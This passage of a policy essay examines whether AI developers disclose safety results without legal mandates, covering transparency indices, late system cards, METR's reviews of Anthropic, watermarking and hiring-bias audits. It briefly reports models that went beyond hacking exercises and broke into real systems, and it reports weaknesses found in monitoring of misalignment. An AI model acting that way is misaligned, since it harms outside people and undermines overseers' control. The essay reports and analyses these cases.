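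Customers probably did not cause this growth. Hersey describes the companies' cooperation as part of an attempt to avoid strict rules. By the summer of 2026 the government had also shown that it could punish a developer, when it imposed export controls on Anthropic after Amazon reported a jailbreaking problem. Axios reports that the government gave the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI a go-ahead before their wide release, although the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision. A developer in this position accepts tests because refusing them is risky, so its cooperation is weak evidence of what it would do if the only pressure came from customers.

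An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary testing framework by 1 August, and the White House then decided not to publish it. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026) lists what outsiders will not learn, including which companies the framework covers, what criteria the evaluators use and what they find. Londoño writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank usually wary of regulation. He accepts that some details of cyberattacks should stay secret, but argues that a test meant to build public trust cannot do so if the public never sees it. A secret test can still lead a developer to repair a flaw, but it does not help a hospital choose between two models.

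The UK AI Security Institute, Britain's government tester, publishes at least some of its findings. On 4 August 2026 it reported on a hacking exercise with Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately left internet access on and that the safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models were off. Under the American framework, the government and the developer could keep a finding like this private.

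### Measuring what developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest record of public disclosure. Researchers from Stanford and other universities check each developer against 100 indicators, such as whether it names its outside evaluators, and give one point for each it meets. The table draws on *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

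| Edition | Companies scored | Where the information came from | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports that the companies submitted | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies' reports; public documents for the other six | 41 | 95 |

The average score fell by 17 points in the first edition after the federal duty ended, but the researchers had also changed the test, so the drop does not by itself show that ending the duty reduced disclosure. They wrote 55 new indicators, reworked 36 and kept nine. Some requirements became stricter. For example, a developer once earned a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now it must list the ones it specifically trained for. A company that published the same documents in both years could therefore have lost points. The rise in 2024 also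 partly reflected a change in method, because companies used the new reports to release information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

Two signs of decline don't depend on the scoring. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, although it remained one of the three highest scorers. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers contacted more companies in 2025, which lowered the percentage, but only seven of the 14 that took part in 2024 did so again. One company that declined said its team was too busy, which suggests that such reports don't win many customers.

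The index also shows that nondisclosure is hard to detect. For the six companies that submitted nothing, the researchers searched public documents and had an AI agent do the same. On average, the agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed for 13 of the 100 indicators. If specialists overlook that much, an ordinary buyer cannot tell whether a developer has withheld a result or put it on an obscure web page. A missing result is then only weak evidence of bad news, which slows unraveling.

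Public ranking gets companies to disclose some information. After the researchers showed companies their preliminary scores, the companies clarified or added enough information to raise the average score by almost ten points. The incentive is reputational and lasts only as long as someone keeps publishing the ranking.

### Capability results and risk results

The same index allows a comparison within companies. The overlap in the table's last row matters because a model that saw the test questions during training will score too well.

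| What the developer published about its flagship model | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Capability tests, at release | 12 |
| The risks it considered | 9 |
| Thresholds at which it would treat a risk as unacceptable | 7 |
| Names of outside bodies it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Tests of whether its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its capability tests | 2 |
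| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Three times as many companies published capability results as risk results. The comparison covers the same companies, models and dates, and no American or European law required them to publish either kind of result when they released these models. Wan and colleagues think companies publish capability results because these help to sell the model, whereas risk results could expose them to lawsuits. Part of the gap has other causes, since some models pose few serious hazards and publishing a detailed weapons test could help a criminal. Still, the gap is the clearest sign in the AI record that developers volunteer the evidence buyers reward, and that buyers mostly don't reward risk results.

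Business customers may be an exception. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other companies. They averaged 78 points, while the seven companies in the middle averaged 36. On the five indicators about risk, these three and Amazon, which also focuses on business customers, met 60% on average, as did Anthropic and OpenAI. The remaining seven companies met about 9%.

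This fits the optimists' view that purchasing departments ask for proof. But the sample contains only four business-focused sellers, and one of them, Amazon, had an overall score of 39, slightly below average. Microsoft, Nvidia and Cohere also sell to businesses and declined to take part. One company refused, saying this kind of transparency was not appropriate for an enterprise-focused firm. The three leaders may be the business vendors that care most about openness.

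The largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues infer that these companies want to avoid a low ranking but gain little from a very high one.

### Promises to the public

The gap between leaders and the rest existed before the federal duty ended. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The withdrawal of the executive order did not affect these commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split them into 30 indicators and looked for public evidence up to 31 December 2024, three weeks before the order ended. The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple lowest with 13%.

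All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements. Eleven companies had published nothing adequate about how they protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model. A score of zero means that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence, so a company may have kept a promise without publishing enough evidence to show it.

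Many developers have also published safety frameworks, the kind of risk plan that Illinois will require. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve of them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 weighted criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most developers could promise much more by adopting practices that others already use. Scores for transparency about evaluation results ranged from 0% to 77%.

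Developers often write in their frameworks that they "may consider" a step such as a pause, or will act "as appropriate". California can now fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives lawyers a further reason to prefer such wording. A promise to consider stopping training at a certain test score is much harder to break than a promise to stop. A mandate that enforces voluntary promises may therefore lead developers to make weaker ones.

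The most recent grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, but a panel of seven outside experts assigns the grades. They reviewed 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Developer | Overall grade, December 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Information sharing, July 2026 | Risk assessment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
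| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B− | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B− | C+ |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | D− |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | – | F | D− | F |

Information sharing drops from B− at the third company to D+ at the fourth. If unraveling were working, developers just behind the leaders would publish nearly as much as they do. The comparison is partly circular, because a developer that publishes little also gives the panel less reason to award it a good overall grade. Even so, fairly good disclosure by three developers has not led the others to do the same.

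Even leading developers have weakened their promises about how they would respond to bad test results. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger limit, some by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement. As in the earlier example, where running a test was worthwhile only while most rivals also ran one, a burdensome promise is easier to keep when competitors have made it too.

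### Late and missing system cards

Some developers have released a model first and published its system card later, or not at all.

| Model | Release | Safety documentation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | May 2024 | System card about twelve weeks later |
| OpenAI Deep Research | February 2025 | System card about three weeks later |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Model card about three weeks later |
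| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No system card at release; OpenAI said it was not a frontier model |
| xAI Grok 4 | July 2025 | Model card about six weeks later |

Four of the five cases came after the federal duty ended, but the longest delay came while it was in force, and the order never required a public card. These developers strained or broke voluntary commitments, and some used a label that seemed to excuse them. Google called its release experimental, and Hersey reports that civil society groups worried about the company's novel way of releasing models. Manufacturers similarly avoided an audit by no longer using the phrase "DRC conflict free". A law that requires a system card for every "release" of a "frontier" model will need to define both words precisely.

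A three-week delay matters because business customers start building on a new model within days, and switching becomes more expensive once they have. A card that arrives after they have chosen a model has less influence on the sale, so the developer gains less from publishing it.

### After the European and Californian rules began

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and California's law in January 2026. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as the American and European compliance deadlines approached. This is the best evidence that mandates have increased what frontier developers disclose. The institute's experts still found that some frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

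Between December 2025 and July 2026, one company's overall grade rose, four fell and three stayed the same. However, the panel graded much more than publication, and the weakened pledges may have lowered grades more than the longer frameworks raised them.

Under the European code of practice, much of the evidence also goes to a regulator. A developer that signs the code must give its framework to the EU's AI Office, whereas California requires large developers to publish theirs. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher on transparency than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more on subjects such as usage policies. The scores cover models from before the European duties began, so companies that were already more transparent may have been more willing to sign. Mistral signed the code and came last in the July 2026 index, while Meta refused to sign and rose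 from sixth to fourth.

No published study seems to have applied the same checklist to the same developers' system cards before and after either law. Such a study would also have to account for the twelve companies that had published frameworks before California required any. Repealing California's requirement might therefore leave the documents online but remove the penalty for ignoring them.

### What outside evaluators can see

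Independent checking depends mainly on the access that developers grant. Anthropic has given increasing access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a trial report that Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published as practice for future obligations under the company's own policy. In March 2026, METR (2026) published a review of a later report, which Anthropic had given it in unredacted form.

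*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October 2026, drew on such access. Anthropic had concluded that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. METR's best guess was the same, but mostly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

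METR had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Disclosure theory predicts this kind of selective disclosure, though here a check that Anthropic had invited revealed it.

The terms of the review favored Anthropic. METR worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, though it did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say they made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept all their conclusions. Readers can be confident of this only because METR described the terms. A developer that used such a veto could keep both the criticism and the veto secret.

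Anthropic then widened METR's access. According to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the company announced on 15 October that it was giving six METR staff members nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over the risk analysis they publish.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November and drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered to the findings, so readers can judge how much to trust the rest.

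Preparing for an outside check can also uncover problems before the evaluator looks at anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models broke into real computer systems. While assembling transcripts for METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity.

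Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Both points are fair, but METR has published conclusions that embarrass Anthropic, and Anthropic widened METR's access in the same month. The arrangement will face a harder test if METR says that a profitable model is too dangerous to release.

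Developers' safety evaluations are not yet comparable. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies don't make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. An auditor can compare two companies' accounts because both follow the same rules, but two reviews of AI risk reports may use different evidence, definitions and thresholds. Anthropic even changed its threshold for automated research between two reports (Anthropic, *Risk Report*, 2026).

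### Models that no customer buys

Developers use some of their most capable models internally before selling them, or without ever selling them. Anthropic's August 2026 report covers one such model, called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than the company's best released model at the time. Such a model can write the code and training data for its successors, so a hidden fault could spread to products that millions of people use. While a model is used only internally, no buyers are choosing it, so they can't reward the developer for proving that it is safe.

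The argument that developers will evaluate safety because customers pay for it therefore fails for internal models. The remaining incentives are law, reputation, pressure from staff and the developer's own need for the results. California requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send the state quarterly summaries. The European code asks for a description of how a developer has used a model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that neither specifies what information developers should disclose or publish, and that no standard form of reporting exists.

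Charnock and colleagues propose a set of questions for developers, such as how long a model works without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Developers would publish summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. Competitors could learn from even a summary how far ahead a developer is, and perhaps hurry as a result. Charnock and colleagues accept that disclosing a large shift of computing power to internal use could have this effect, and would restrict such figures to confidential reports.

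Some voluntary checking of developers' internal AI use already exists. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in early 2026 of the AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. The companies had no customers to impress with the results, so the pilot is weak evidence against the view that developers do only what buyers reward. However, it covered only four companies, all of which chose to participate.

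### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The law against deception still applies to voluntary claims. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and later that month demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

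An investigator with subpoena power can demand every test result, including those a developer left out of its system card, and ask whether the published selection misled customers. Even a small chance of such a demand makes selective reporting riskier.

The inquiry may also encourage developers to publish less. Anthropic and OpenAI have the two highest overall grades in the July 2026 index, and their long system cards contain hundreds of statements that an investigator can compare with internal documents. A developer that publishes almost nothing gives an investigator far fewer statements to check. If the inquiry ends in penalties for careless wording, company lawyers will probably recommend shorter and vaguer reports. Penalties for hiding known bad results would discourage disclosure less, since a developer could avoid them by publishing more.

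### Did the federal repeal cause any of this?

Withdrawing the duty probably explains little of the fall in the Transparency Index, because the duty required reports to the government, not publication. Meta and Mistral had the largest falls, of 29 and 37 points, but the order probably did not cover either company's scored model, because both models seem to have been below its size threshold. Wang and colleagues had also found large gaps between companies while the duty still applied.

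The growth in federal testing is no better evidence for the optimists. Companies signed the new agreements while the government was threatening licenses and export controls, and while California and the EU were adding their own duties. The models had also changed. Testing whether a model could attack computer networks was of limited interest in 2023, but by 2026 models were breaking into real systems during tests. Developers would have run more such tests under any law, and the longer system cards that result don't show that customers are paying for the testing.

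Rising capabilities and new laws cannot easily explain the gap between the capability results and the risk results that a company publishes on the same day. The gap suggests that if governments removed the remaining legal duties, developers would keep publishing capability scores, but risk results would depend on a few developers' policies, their largest customers and fear of future laws.

Researchers could improve this evidence with little work by rescoring past editions of the Transparency Index on the nine indicators that never changed. They could also archive every system card on its release date and record the same few items each time, such as the tests, the scores and the outside evaluators. Wang and colleagues found that companies often remove old documents from their websites, so measuring the effect of a future repeal requires collecting them before it happens.

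## Provenance marks, activity logs and bias audits

Customers learn something from a safety test of the model they are buying, but not from a provenance mark, because someone who asks a program for a picture already knows that AI made it. The mark helps people who see the picture later, but they don't pay the developer. Activity logs are easier to sell, since a business that runs an AI system often needs them itself.

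### How the marks work

The main industry format for signed metadata is Content Credentials, which the C2PA coalition designed for "global, opt-in, adoption" (C2PA, 2025). A valid signature shows which company's software handled a file, but the metadata is easy to lose. OpenAI lists screenshots, uploads, file format changes and resizing among the causes. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) reports that social media platforms often strip metadata automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy.

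An image watermark is harder to lose. A developer can add it to the finished image, as changes too small to see, or build it into the random noise from which some models generate an image. A third method, fingerprinting, does not change the image. The developer stores a short code calculated from each image and later compares a suspect image's code with the stored ones.

A text watermark uses the model's choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and…". Either "overcast" or "grey" would fit, and normally a random number determines which one the model writes. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice instead. In a simplified case where a text has 100 places with two equally good words, marked text matches the key at all 100, while human text matches it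 at about 50 by chance. Where only one word is right, as after "2 + 2 =", the key can't affect the choice, so code and short factual answers carry little of the watermark.

Editing weakens the mark quickly. In OpenAI's own test, reported in ICTjournal's *Google et OpenAI renforcent le marquage des contenus générés par IA* (2026), replacing a quarter of the words with synonyms cut the detection rate from 92% to 17% on texts of 400 tokens (roughly 300 words). One likely reason is that each new word also disturbs the calculation for the words after it. If the calculation uses the four preceding words, all five words must be unchanged, so only 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the original choices remain intact.

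*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the open-source version of Google's watermarking method, which Anthropic adapted for Claude. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, the detector caught 39% of marked prose at 200 tokens and up to 59% at 400, but did little better than chance on code.

Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 essays of 400 tokens each, 100 of them written by a watermarked model. At these rates the detector flags 59 of the 100 and nine of the other 900, so a flagged essay has an 87% chance of coming from the model. The model also wrote 41 of the 932 unflagged essays, so the absence of a flag lowers that chance from 10% to about 4%. This applies only to that model, since every developer has its own key. Even a correct flag proves only that the model was involved. Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote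 from text that it heavily edited.

### Fifty image generators

Rijsbosch and colleagues made at least two pictures with each of 50 popular image generators and checked them for provenance marks. The EU had already passed a law requiring such marks, but the requirement would not apply until August 2026.

| Type of service | Services tested | With a machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | 10 | 8 |
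| Service that discloses whose model it uses | 15 | 6 |
| Model or app hosted on the platform Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| Service that doesn't disclose whose model it uses | 15 | 3 |
| All | 50 | 19 (38%) |

Twelve of the 19 services with marks used metadata and eight used an invisible watermark (Google's Gemini used both). Six of the eight watermarks came from a free software library that accompanies popular open models, and the services never mentioned them. Customers can't choose a service for a mark they don't know about, so only 13 of the 50 services (26%) had a mark that could have attracted them.

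The study also found evidence that some customers will pay to get rid of a mark. Nine services put a visible AI label on their pictures, and five of them let the customer remove it. Three of those five added the label only in the free version. People may mind an invisible mark less, because it doesn't spoil the picture.

If customers did not want the marks, the developers must have had other reasons for adding them. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that many of the companies that marked their images also run a social network, a search engine or a design platform. These companies may want to keep AI images from flooding their own services or contaminating their training data for new models. Small app makers have neither motive, and many left the marks out even when the underlying model's developer marked images in its own service.

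Nobody seems to have repeated the 50-service count since the duty began. Google's totals have grown. By October 2026 it had marked more than 180 billion images and videos, and its detector also recognized content from partners such as OpenAI and Nvidia. These figures cover the largest companies, which were already the most likely to mark their output in 2025.

### Three developers and one text watermark

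Text is a better test, because three leading developers had similar technology and behaved differently. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini apps since 2024, two years before the duty began. OpenAI had a watermark ready by about 2023 but did not release it. According to The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, which drew on reporting by The Wall Street Journal in August 2024, the company was divided over whether to release it, because this seemed responsible but could hurt its business. Almost 30% of the ChatGPT users OpenAI surveyed said they would use the product less if it had a watermark.

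In October 2026 OpenAI announced a text watermark after all, "in response to the EU AI Act" (*Our approach to EU text provenance rules*). It will mark text automatically only in the EU. Business customers who use its models through their own software can turn the mark on anywhere, but it is off by default. Anthropic also cites the act, but it marks text worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the mark to one region. It says it is still evaluating other approaches.

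An EU mandate therefore leads developers to add provenance marks outside the EU only when they find it hard to separate their markets. If the EU repealed the mandate, Google would probably keep adding marks, OpenAI would probably stop, and Anthropic might do either.

Some of Anthropic's customers reacted angrily. Nemecek and colleagues cite press reports of canceled subscriptions. Within a week of the announcement, more than ten thousand people had bookmarked a tool that claimed to remove the mark. In Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), a technology blogger called it "patently offensive" that anything but his own needs should affect text generated for him.

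There is little support for the most common complaint about watermarks, that they make the output worse. In tests by Nemecek and colleagues, the watermark changed prose no more than rerunning the model with a different random seed. On programming problems, it lowered one model's correctness by three percentage points and had no measurable effect on the other's. But these were open models, and outsiders cannot run the same comparison on Claude because they cannot switch its watermark off. Anthropic could settle the question by releasing matched outputs with and without the watermark. Until it does, customers give a developer that marks its text carefully no more credit than one that does it badly.

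### Why customers won't pay for provenance

Suppose a mark costs a customer $5 a month in inconvenience but reduces doubt for 1,000 readers, a benefit worth two cents a month to each. Society gains $15 a month, but the customer does best to choose a generator without marks. Better information would not change this, because the customer already knows everything the mark would reveal. Unraveling works when customers learn something about the product from the seller's silence. A person who makes fake pictures to deceive others will avoid a marked generator at any price.

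Makers of genuine content have the opposite incentive. A news photographer gains if viewers can confirm that a picture came from a camera, and camera manufacturers use the same C2PA format. If most genuine photographs were signed, viewers could start to distrust unsigned ones, and honest photographers would sign without a mandate. This would require platforms to pass the signature on to viewers.

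### What happens on social media

Indicator, an online publication, has twice posted AI content on five platforms that had promised to label it. In October 2025 Indicator found correct labels on 169 of 516 posts, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos.

| Platform | AI posts labeled, March 2026 |
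|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% of images (15 of 105) |

These tests measure labels, which can be missing even when the metadata survives. An Adobe executive who works on the standard told Indicator that many platforms read the metadata but sometimes use it only internally. Other failures occur because companies' voluntary measures use incompatible formats. Meta's image generator records AI origin in a metadata field from the press standards body IPTC. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* explains that Instagram recognized some of these images, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

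### Did delay slow adoption?

California moved the start of its AI Transparency Act from January to August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The EU kept its August date for new systems but gave those already on the market until December. There is no sign that adoption fell in the meantime. Indicator ran one audit before California's original date and one after. In the second, every platform except Instagram labeled a larger share of posts, and Google attached metadata more consistently.

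However, companies timed much of their work to the new deadlines. EBU Spotlight (2026) reports that several large technology companies introduced detectors in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that the company began by marking text from models launched on or after 2 August, and later extended the marks to models as old as Claude Opus 3. The delays lasted four and seven months and ended on fixed dates, so companies had little reason to abandon work they would soon need. A delay without an end date could have a larger effect.

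The deadline did not bring full compliance either. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* examined 13 large providers after 2 August and found that seven had no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six providers' detectors recognized every image from its own company's generator. Enforcement had barely begun. Poland's AI office, the first national body of its kind in the EU, started work on 28 October, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (凤凰网, 2026).

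Access to the text detectors is narrower still. Anthropic offers its detector to approved groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers, and OpenAI plans to start with researchers and specialist organizations. An ordinary reader may therefore have no way to check a marked text.

### Activity logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that someone can later trace a dangerous malfunction. Providers and the businesses that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, the log must also include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest.

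Many businesses will want logs before then. Suppose a retailer's AI agent orders 500 pallets of paint instead of 50. The log can show whether an employee typed the wrong number, the stock database was out of date or the model made the mistake, and so whether the retailer or the vendor should pay. A lender needs similar records to answer a customer who disputes a refusal. *Pramana* (2026) likewise argues that an auditor checking closed hiring software for bias has to reconstruct each candidate's score from the logs. It proposes recording the evidence for each claim as the system runs.

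Vendors that sell to businesses have a commercial reason to provide logs, because their customers want them for their own disputes, and storing logs usually costs little. But customers want logs only for that purpose. They have no reason to show them to outsiders and may prefer to delete records that could help a rejected applicant sue. Without a mandate, companies would probably still produce logs but keep them for shorter periods and disclose fewer. This prediction rests on incentives alone, because nobody seems to have published a count of vendors that offer logs.

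### The software attestation that Washington dropped

In September 2022 the White House told federal agencies to buy software only from producers that attested to using secure development practices. A common attestation form followed in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. The Office of Management and Budget ended the requirement on 23 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes the office's complaint about "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes".

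Agencies may still use the form or ask for a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components so that a buyer can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects the program. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) says that both are now optional and that vendors will probably face more uncertainty. There seems to be no public count of agencies that still ask for either document, or of vendors that still supply component lists.

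Vendors' statements suggest that established companies will continue the underlying work. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner writes that his organization, the software makers' group SAFECode, did not find the attestation especially burdensome. He argues that any company with a mature security program will almost certainly meet the standard behind it and produce evidence along the way. SAFECode's main objection was that the form covered only part of that standard. These statements provide little evidence about vendors without a mature program, whose attestations were the ones that could have given buyers new information.

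Comparability is likely to suffer first. Under the old rule, a vendor with 20 agency customers could give them all the same form. Now one agency may want the form, another a component list and a third nothing. But the memorandum encourages agencies to design requirements for their own risks, so an agency with skilled staff could get better evidence than the form provided.

This case differs from most repeals because the government was also the customer. The optimists expect buyers to demand proof after a repeal, but here the mandate was itself a buyer's demand, and the buyer withdrew it. An AI vendor whose main customer is the government would lose its legal reason to comply and much of its commercial reason at the same time.

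### New York City's bias audits

New York City, by contrast, has a mandate in force but little proof. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has prohibited employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates ten business days before using the tool.

The audit compares selection rates. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 30% divided by 40%, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using a tool with a low ratio as long as it publishes the figure.

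In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5%) and notices to candidates from 13. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, and a common rule of thumb treats ratios below that as a sign of possible discrimination. The audited tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them.

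An outsider cannot tell how many of the other 373 employers broke the law. The duty covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its software does. An employer with no published audit may use no AI, may use a tool it considers exempt, or may be hiding a bad ratio. The same problem arises in Dye's model, where a seller with bad news cannot be told apart from one with no news, but here it weakens a mandate. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) attributes the law's limited effect to this discretion.

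Employers also gain little from publishing. A low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue under federal discrimination law, while a high one probably attracts few extra applicants. Applicants rarely choose an employer for its software, and many don't know that software screens them.

Enforcement did not make up for this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to the compliance site RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the comptroller's office reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city had found one. The city had particular trouble when an employer disclosed neither its use of AI nor an audit, according to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog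 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Nothing on an employer's website reveals an undisclosed hiring tool, whereas a food inspector in Wales can see from the street that a restaurant has no hygiene sticker.

The audits that did appear can also mislead. City guidance lets a vendor pool data from several employers. Suppose one employer's tool selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, and another's selects 25 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. Each tool has an impact ratio of 0.5, but in the pooled data both sexes have a selection rate of 37.5%, so the ratio is 1. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* warns that the city's guidance does not account for this difference between pooled results and results for each position. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool and what evidence to collect.

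Repealing Local Law 144 would therefore remove few audits, but the small drop would not show that employers valued them. To learn whether they do, the city would first have to find out which employers use automated hiring tools, for example by requiring every large employer to state in its job advertisements whether it uses them.

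## Model cards for health AI: a mandate introduced and removed

Health care offers the closest direct test of the two predictions because the US government introduced a nationwide AI disclosure duty and then withdrew it. Since January 2025, makers of certified health-record software have had to supply a model card for each predictive tool in it. On 28 October 2026 the government published a rule that ends this duty on 28 December, so the effect of removing it is still unknown.

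### What HTI-1 required

The duty came from a rule called HTI-1, which the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), issued in December 2023. ONC certifies the software in which hospitals and doctors keep patient records. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programs. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software (HHS, 2023), so a condition of certification works much like a mandate.

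HTI-1 covered any tool that learns relationships from training data and uses them to predict, classify, recommend, evaluate or analyze. Vendors did not have to offer such tools, according to the law firm Mintz in *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), but those that did had to give users 31 facts about each one, called source attributes. The duty applied to tools that came as part of certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), so a company that sold a hospital a separate tool could fall outside it.

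Vendors had to write the facts in plain language and either show them in the software or link to them from it (HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024)). They also had to manage each tool's risks. Ropes & Gray's *HHS ONC Finalizes Rule with New Requirements for Use of AI* (2023) describes a continuing duty to review the attributes and risk practices and update them as necessary. But HTI-1 set no minimum accuracy for tools, so hospitals had to judge for themselves whether a tool was good enough.

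### A card for a sepsis alert

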